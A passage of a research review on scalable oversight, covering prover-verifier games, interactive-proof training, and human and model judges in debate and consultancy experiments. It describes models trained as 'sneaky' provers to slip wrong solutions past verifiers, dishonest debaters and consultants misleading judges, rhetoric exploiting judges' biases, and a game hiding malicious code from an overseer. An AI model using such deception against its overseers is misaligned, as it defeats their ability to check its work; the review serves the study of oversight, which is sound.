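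2. The prover learns both roles. As the "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that do.

The next round starts with fresh copies of both models, but the verifier's examples now include the latest deceptive solutions. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. A sneaky solution lays out every step clearly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100.

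Kirchner and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, an equilibrium of this game corresponds exactly to completeness and soundness. The proof assumes the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but a language model can't compute every such function, and training may not reach the equilibrium. Still, the verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new sneaky provers trained on three different rewards. After the first round, no attack of up to 8,000 training steps succeeded against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three kinds of attack worked on an even smaller verifier until the fifth round.

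To test readability, 75 contractors judged solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made almost 16,000 judgements on an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they were as accurate as they had been with the starting model, although the prover now solved substantially more problems.

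Models trained for readability in this way were less accurate than models trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone.

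### What the theorem did not predict

The theorem predicts soundness against the sneaky prover, and the attacks that were tried support that. It doesn't predict that people will find the solutions easier to judge, because a small model could have learned to rely on patterns that mean nothing to a person. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions legible to small models were also legible to people.

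In another experiment, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no separate roles, and retrained the verifier whenever the prover had learned to fool it. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people got no better at judging the solutions, which suggests that one can improve without the other. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The evidence that later sneaky solutions fooled people more often comes from the same pilot.

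The theorem also did not help in choosing the reward. Training went worse with the reward closest to the theorem's conditions than with one that broke them by penalising every solution of below-average persuasiveness, even correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the first reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise which role had written a solution without checking the mathematics. Under the second reward, a very small model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last round.

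Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. So even if the game works at intermediate size gaps, it is uncertain whether people can act as the verifier for much stronger models. The method also needs known answers for training, and supervisors lack these for the tasks where they most need help.

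Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver for correctness, then a translator to rewrite its solutions so a verifier could check them, without changing the answers. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. The prover trained in their version of the ordinary game managed only 22.3%. They note that this prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its poor score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

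### Average and worst cases

An interactive proof has to be sound for every input, but a trained verifier can be right about nearly every ordinary claim and still accept a few false ones that a prover could seek out. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that this difference undermines the 2021 theorem when some of its restrictions are removed. Anil and colleagues had assumed that the prover always sends the same message for the same input, and had limited how the verifier could randomise. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium of the game may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

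Hammond and Adam-Day address this by scoring both players on the verifier's worst case instead of its average, and by letting them exchange several messages. The equilibria in which the verifier commits first then correspond to valid interactive proofs. But nobody can measure the worst case on a finite set of examples, so they give conditions under which good average performance is enough. They also propose adding a third player that searches for inputs the verifier gets wrong.

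They matched several games to complexity classes. The one-message game of 2021 corresponds to NP, their game with one prover and many messages to PSPACE, and a version with two provers who can't communicate to NEXP. The PSPACE result relies on Shamir's theorem, so it wouldn't apply to questions that depend on a black box such as human judgement.

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. It could pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. When the game allowed several messages, the verifier learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. In the one-message game, it couldn't ask the question, and its performance didn't improve. As the theory predicted, the verifier needed to be able to question the prover. But debate and the two-prover game didn't help either, despite their high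 complexity classes. Hammond and Adam-Day think the method was harder to learn with a second prover.

The second experiment is closer to real oversight. GPT-4o generated arguments about whether Python programs met their specifications, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the multi-message games with one and two provers improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

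That comparison depended on the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the games' average accuracy changed little. Some of the original advantage may have come from a poorly trained baseline. The games did make fewer errors that persisted across all ten attempts at a problem, and the new training reduced these further, especially for debate. But neither experiment used the full methods that the theorems require, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the approach as a guarantee of safety. They also note that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it could also use on people.

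### Proof for a single answer

Suppose a student asks a model an algebra question and it answers 42. Even if the student knows that the model gets 90% of such questions right, this answer could be wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) address this by training the model to prove each answer to a verifier. Only the model is trained. The verifier is an ordinary program whose soundness a person has proved. It sends the model queries about each answer, then accepts or rejects the answer.

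For every question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, even from a prover with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. But the model's acceptance rate is an average over a particular set of questions. If the verifier accepts 95% of the model's answers to those questions and *s* is 0.1%, at least 94.9% of the answers are correct.

Soundness limits the fraction of wrong answers that pass, but the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher. If a model answers one in 1,000 questions correctly and *s* = 0.1%, about one of its 999 wrong answers may also pass, so half of its accepted answers could be wrong. The verifier can prevent this by repeating the questioning until *s* is small enough.

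Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two integers and prove its answer. The proofs are short. For example, 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 because it divides both numbers and 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. For other pairs, the prover may have to multiply the numbers by suitable integers before subtracting.

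Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own conversations with the verifier and learns from the accepted ones. The second method requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so developers can use transcript learning first. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches the desired success rate, but under simplifying assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy.

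This method uses more of the original theory than any of the others, but its guarantee limits it to a narrow range of tasks. Someone has to write the verifier and prove it sound, which nobody can do for a question such as whether a contract is fair. Chen and colleagues point out that the method concerns computations that already have interactive proofs.

Amit and colleagues regard the now common use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of their second method. The training rule is similar, but the guarantee usually doesn't carry over, because tests can miss errors and a list of known answers can't be used to check answers to new questions.

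### Generators and verifiers for mathematical proofs

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and another to grade them. Mathematicians supplied the first grades, on a scale where a complete proof scores 1, one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0.

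A verifier rewarded only for matching those grades could give a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. So Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. By this model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate.

The proof writer also grades its own work. Its proof counts for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer rates it as worthless and accurately explains why, but nothing if the writer rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

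As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues then had the verifier examine each proof many times, and gave the proof full marks if no reported flaw was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely. With extensive search and repeated checking, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's own grading.

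The method uses the two roles from prover-verifier games but little of their theory. No model is assigned to defend a false theorem, and the verifier isn't weaker than the prover, because the proof writer starts each round as a copy of it. A proof would get full marks if every copy overlooked an error in it. The results show that training against a learned verifier can produce excellent proofs, but not that a weak verifier can safely supervise a stronger prover.

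A formal checker can supply better labels for training verifiers. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in natural language, then trained verifiers on the labels. These verifiers beat ones trained on an established set of human labels on four of five benchmarks. They read ordinary proofs without Lean, so they can still make mistakes that Lean wouldn't. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Lean and how much from training on proofs, because there was no comparison with labels from a language model on the same proofs.

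Other researchers have studied what guarantees a learned verifier can have. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives conditions under which a learned verifier can check any chain of reasoning, as long as the problems resemble those in training. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) extends such guarantees to models that adapt to the verifier's earlier verdicts. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time completes the proof unaided about once in 1,024 attempts, but if a reliable verifier rejects each wrong step, it needs only about 20 tries at single steps. Both papers prove theorems about learning from examples and do more than borrow the terms "complete" and "sound", but their theorems still require a source of correct verdicts during training.

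### A person as the verifier

*Trust but Verify* (2026) assigned the roles of prover and verifier to existing language models, without training them for the game. One model answers expert questions, a second challenges it, and the second model's verdict determines whether the answer is reported or withheld. The setup is structured like an interactive proof, but the verdict is just a model's opinion, so there is no guaranteed limit on how often a false answer passes.

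*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes a person the verifier and allows for human mistakes. The person checks one detail after another, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The guarantee requires known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

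More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1/2, even allowing for human mistakes, and a true claim passes with probability 95%. After five checks, at most about 3% of false claims and about 77% of true ones survive. After ten, at most about 0.1% of false claims and about 60% of true ones do. A tired or less expert reviewer would reject more true claims.

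Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements for a conference schedule. If the schedule violates only one of 20 requirements, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 59 independent random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 would be better. As with single-prover proofs about human judgement, spot checks save work only when a false claim causes errors in many places.

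The theorems do extend interactive proofs, because they hold whatever strategy the model uses. But the two error limits have to be established for each application, and Zhang and colleagues haven't measured them in people. They tested the idea with a second language model as the verifier, on difficult questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. In ordinary runs, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

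## Experiments with human judges

Later experiments measured how often judges got the right answer, which the OpenAI team's physics debates of 2019 and 2020 did not. Their results can be used to test prediction 1, that judges do better with two opposed debaters than alone or with one adviser, and prediction 2, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Short written debates

The first of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the passages and argue for answers, half of them wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who chose between a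 right and a wrong answer. They could open the passage for only 90 seconds, which wasn't enough time to read it all.

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage | 68.0% |
| Passage and quotations | 73.3% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments | 71.7% |

These figures cover about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. So the quotations helped, but the arguments gave no further benefit. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

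The two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. In one story, an alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. One writer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

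This time the judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot with 32, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. Without arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time, chose the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage unsure judges to abstain, the figures were 66.7% and 13.7% without arguments, and 64.7% and 13.3% with them. The arguments made no significant difference under either payment scheme.

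Both results count against prediction 1, at least for short debates in which the judge can't ask questions. But the comparison was demanding, because the judges without arguments still saw the quotations that the opposing writers had picked, which are part of what a debate provides. In the first study, quotations and arguments together beat the passage alone by almost four percentage points.

### Debate against a single adviser

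*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used harder QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judge completely. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

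The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

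With human experts, debate was significantly more accurate, and the sessions were about a third shorter. The researchers estimated from the debaters' feedback that a few questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, which limited achievable accuracy to about 92.5%.

The results also support prediction 2. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest human debaters won only 16% of the time. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Better debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these mistakes. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and getting it should become harder as consultants become more skilled.

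Michael and colleagues also point to the difference between GPT-4 and human experts, who were more skilled. With human experts, judges' accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy, as supporters of debate would hope, but neither difference was statistically significant. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to be recognized.

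The experiment had other weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over time. They also acknowledge that liars may have a winning strategy that their debaters didn't find. And the judges started with almost no opinion, since they had no prior beliefs about the plots of obscure stories. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

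### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated claims as true or false before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which acted either as two debaters or as one consultant. The debaters and consultants had reference sources to cite. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

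| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, who were talked out of correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates. The sceptical judges' final accuracy didn't differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

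Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. It was 69.8% accurate after debates, about the same as people. When they gave both the judge and the debaters their participants' demographic details and beliefs, the judge's accuracy rose to 78.5%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 507 participants. It used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computers. Each participant chose between two specific claims, one true and one false. For example, one claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and then gave up. Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up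 to 100 words each, or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. Afterwards, they chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group but didn't improve in the consultancy group. Two other groups also read a debate before having a discussion, and the table shows their answers from just before the discussion began.

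| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The main result probably overstates the benefit, because that group started well below the others by chance. Only its gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But across the three debate groups together, the share of correct answers rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. After consultancy, about as many people switched to the right answer as away from it, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate therefore seems to favour the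 truth here, which matches prediction 2, but the effect is modest, and 59% is far below the 90% that the OpenAI team had aimed for in 2020.

In another group, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before reading the debate. The benefit may carry over to related questions, but their accuracy wasn't significantly better than guessing.

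Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with models as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not significantly. All three small open models got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, debate significantly helped two of the five proprietary models. It made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when instructed to hold true beliefs and even less accurate when instructed to hold false ones.

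### Access to evidence or help with reasoning

In the debate theorem, the judge and the debaters see the same question, and the debaters' only advantage is that they can do more computation, such as counting primes.

The questions in the study by Michael and colleagues would be manageable for anyone who spent half an hour reading the story, but the judges couldn't see it. A debater could often supply what they were missing by quoting the right sentence. The gain may therefore show that debaters are good at finding evidence, without showing that judges can follow reasoning they couldn't have produced. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which found that people judged debates between models better than other models did, has the same limitation.

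Only the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues separates the two effects, and in that study the quotations accounted for the entire gain. The amount of evidence can't explain why debate beat consultancy in 2023, though, because the human consultants quoted more of the story than the debaters did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%, and their judges still did worse. An opponent helps by quoting what the other side left out.

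Hiding text from the judge resembles one part of the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read, and a judge who reaches the right verdict after seeing 3.5% of a story saves that kind of reading. This could matter for questions about a million documents, which no person has time to read. But experiments with hidden text don't test the harder part of the theory, in which each step of a long argument depends on the steps before it.

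The other studies avoid the problem to different degrees:

- The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 avoid it completely, because the judge saw the whole puzzle.
- Parrish and colleagues gave judges the passage and showed the same quotations with and without arguments. They found no benefit from the arguments.
- Carro and colleagues used no hidden text, and the debaters had no sources that they could prove genuine. But the debaters still knew facts that the judges didn't, and the questions required little reasoning.
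- Rahman and colleagues avoid it only in part, because their debaters could cite sources that the judges hadn't read.

The best evidence that debate helps people comes from experiments on questions of fact. No experiment that reported accuracies has tested whether people can judge a long chain of reasoning they couldn't have worked out alone.

### Consultancy as a baseline

Michael and colleagues made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, a design that later studies copied. They wanted to imitate the worst case of training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is, and to have judges start with even odds in both conditions.

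Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half of the time makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who trusts such a consultant completely is right only half of the time, whereas a real model that chooses its own answer may be right much more often. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it and in 37% when the consultant argued against it. If those rates stayed the same, judges would do as well with a consultant who was right about 70% of the time as they did with debate.

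In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it selects. Recchia and colleagues used a version of this with 192 people, who answered questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answers.

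Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit. However, the arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong, which is where a supervisor most needs help. That finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

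A forced consultant is also a weak comparison because the judge hears only one side. Debate adds the other side's case and also lets the two sides respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a model as the judge and separated these two changes with a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge heard a consultant for each answer but the consultants didn't respond to each other.

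| What the judge heard | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate consultants | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat the single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Almost all of that lead came from hearing both sides on easy questions, but the exchange between the debaters may have contributed up to 3.7 points on hard ones. None of the studies with human judges after 2022 tested hearing both sides without that exchange, so some of the advantage they report for debate over consultancy may come from hearing a second opinion.

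*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes measuring how much more a protocol rewards telling the truth than deceiving. This measure is closer to prediction 2 than judge accuracy is, because debate is meant to produce a reward for training.

### Mistakes that people share

The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, but people tend to make the same mistakes, which a debater could learn to exploit. In the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. Broadly correct beliefs can also mislead people. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

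Recchia and colleagues studied people's tendencies to trust a machine's answer and to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). In their second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. This half was right 73% of the time and the rest 74%, so neither group did better than GPT-4 alone.

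They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. Part of that success probably came from people already knowing some answers that the model didn't. This advantage will shrink as models learn more.

Neither of these experiments was a full debate, in which an opponent could point out the judge's mistake. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric still sways judges when an opponent can reply. Each of the 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical style that the researchers had designed to exploit a known bias. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence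 interval 2.9 to 14.2).

That is close to the ten-point gain in the three debate groups studied by Carro and colleagues, so a liar with a rhetorical advantage might cancel much of the benefit of debate. However, the tasks were different, and Liu and colleagues used only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one model judge. The style helped whichever side used it, right or wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used it, though training two copies of one model might produce such debates.

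### Juries and questions to avoid

One proposed remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026, according to Carro and colleagues, that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They warned that a jury whose members share a bias would not correct the error. Their argument was theoretical, and they called for experiments.

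Carro and colleagues tested the idea by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining each group's verdicts. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Probability theory predicts a small gain like this. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 63% of the time. When judges are wrong more often than right, as they were before the debate, the majority is wrong even more often.

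Discussing the debate in groups for three to ten minutes didn't improve the human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after discussion with two AI models, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that discussion works better when the judges are varied. When Carro and colleagues formed three-member panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who were wrong corrected theirs in only 17.7%. Forcing the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these judges differed both in the underlying model and in the personal background the researchers assigned them, so it's unclear which difference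 mattered.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

Three judges cut the variance by two-thirds if their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 13% if ρ = 0.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges couldn't cut it by more than 20%. In the paper's test, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. The same formula applies to people, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that people share mistakes too.

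UK AISI proposed another remedy, which is to let Bob mark questions that people can't be trusted to answer. None of these experiments tested such a rule. The closest evidence comes from judges who decide for themselves when they are unsure. When Parrish and colleagues rewarded abstaining in their two-turn study, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% with arguments, but judges also gave fewer right answers. In a combined sample from Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

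Confidence is a poor guide to the errors that matter most, because people are often sure of the mistakes they share. Judges in the 2023 debates were overconfident when they felt most certain. When they gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being right, it was right 88% of the time.

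## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers have tested debate with a weaker language model as the judge. This lets them run thousands of debates and vary how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. In the experiments below, researchers instructed existing models to argue for an answer, without training them by debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once debate training has converged, so experiments without it are indirect evidence.

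### Selecting persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, used science-fiction stories from QuALITY and hid them from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done with human debaters. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations.

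| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also compared 20 debaters of varying skill. Judges reached the right answer more often when the debaters were better at winning, but less often when consultants were more persuasive. The selection process used only the judge's likely approval, not the correct answer, so it rewarded roughly what training would reward. Even so, it helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This supports prediction 2, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for debaters who can prove their quotations are real.

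Much of the judge's accuracy came from the quotations. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Free text let the dishonest side invent its own story. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

### When nothing is hidden

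Khan and colleagues had also tried debates in which the judge had all the information the debaters had. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, as a judge, didn't benefit from debates between copies of GPT-4 either. Some of these tests were hard to run because a debater assigned a wrong answer to an exam question would often concede.

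Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with nine tasks that included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

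| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the researchers again assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges believed a consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they caught wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of the right ones. For training, catching wrong answers may matter more than average accuracy, because a judge that believes a mistake will reinforce it.

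Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges did poorly because developers had trained them to answer questions rather than to weigh arguments. The models in both studies are long out of date, but results with newer judges are still inconclusive. Carro and colleagues, for example, found that debate helped some recent models and hurt others.

### The gap that the theorem assumes

In the debate theorem, the debaters differ from the judge only in how much they can compute. Experiments that hide a story from the judge give the debaters more information instead. When the judge is a smaller model, the debaters know more facts and reason more reliably. But their computing power is also limited, and they may be no better than the judge at finding a particular error. The judge may also fail at the small steps that the theorem assumes it can do. If debate doesn't help such a judge, the debaters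 may have had nothing useful to add, or the judge may have been unable to use what they said.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* came closer to creating a gap in computation between debaters and judge by giving only the debaters a calculator, which does arithmetic but supplies no facts about the question. However, the questions were grade-school word problems, which don't need a long chain of dependent steps.

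The benchmark also addresses a problem with using judge accuracy to compare methods. Suppose the judge simply believes whatever answer the model chooses. Current models usually choose the right answer to such questions, so the judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight. The benchmark instead measures the reward for honesty:

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the model earns about 0.29 more by being honest than by lying. Debate produced the largest difference. Consultancy did worse than giving the judge no arguments, because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The test used only 100 questions and one judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

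### Wider gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap between overseer and overseen grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If a system's rating in an oversight game is *E*ₛ and the overseer's is *E*ₒ, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each model also had a rating for general ability, based on people's votes comparing chatbots. The researchers then measured how much greater general ability improved a model's rating in each role.

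In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, stronger models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat because each debater faced an equally strong opponent. For a given pair of debaters, oversight was therefore less successful with a weaker judge, but stronger debaters didn't make the judge's task harder. In a game where one model hid malicious behaviour in code and another looked for it, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

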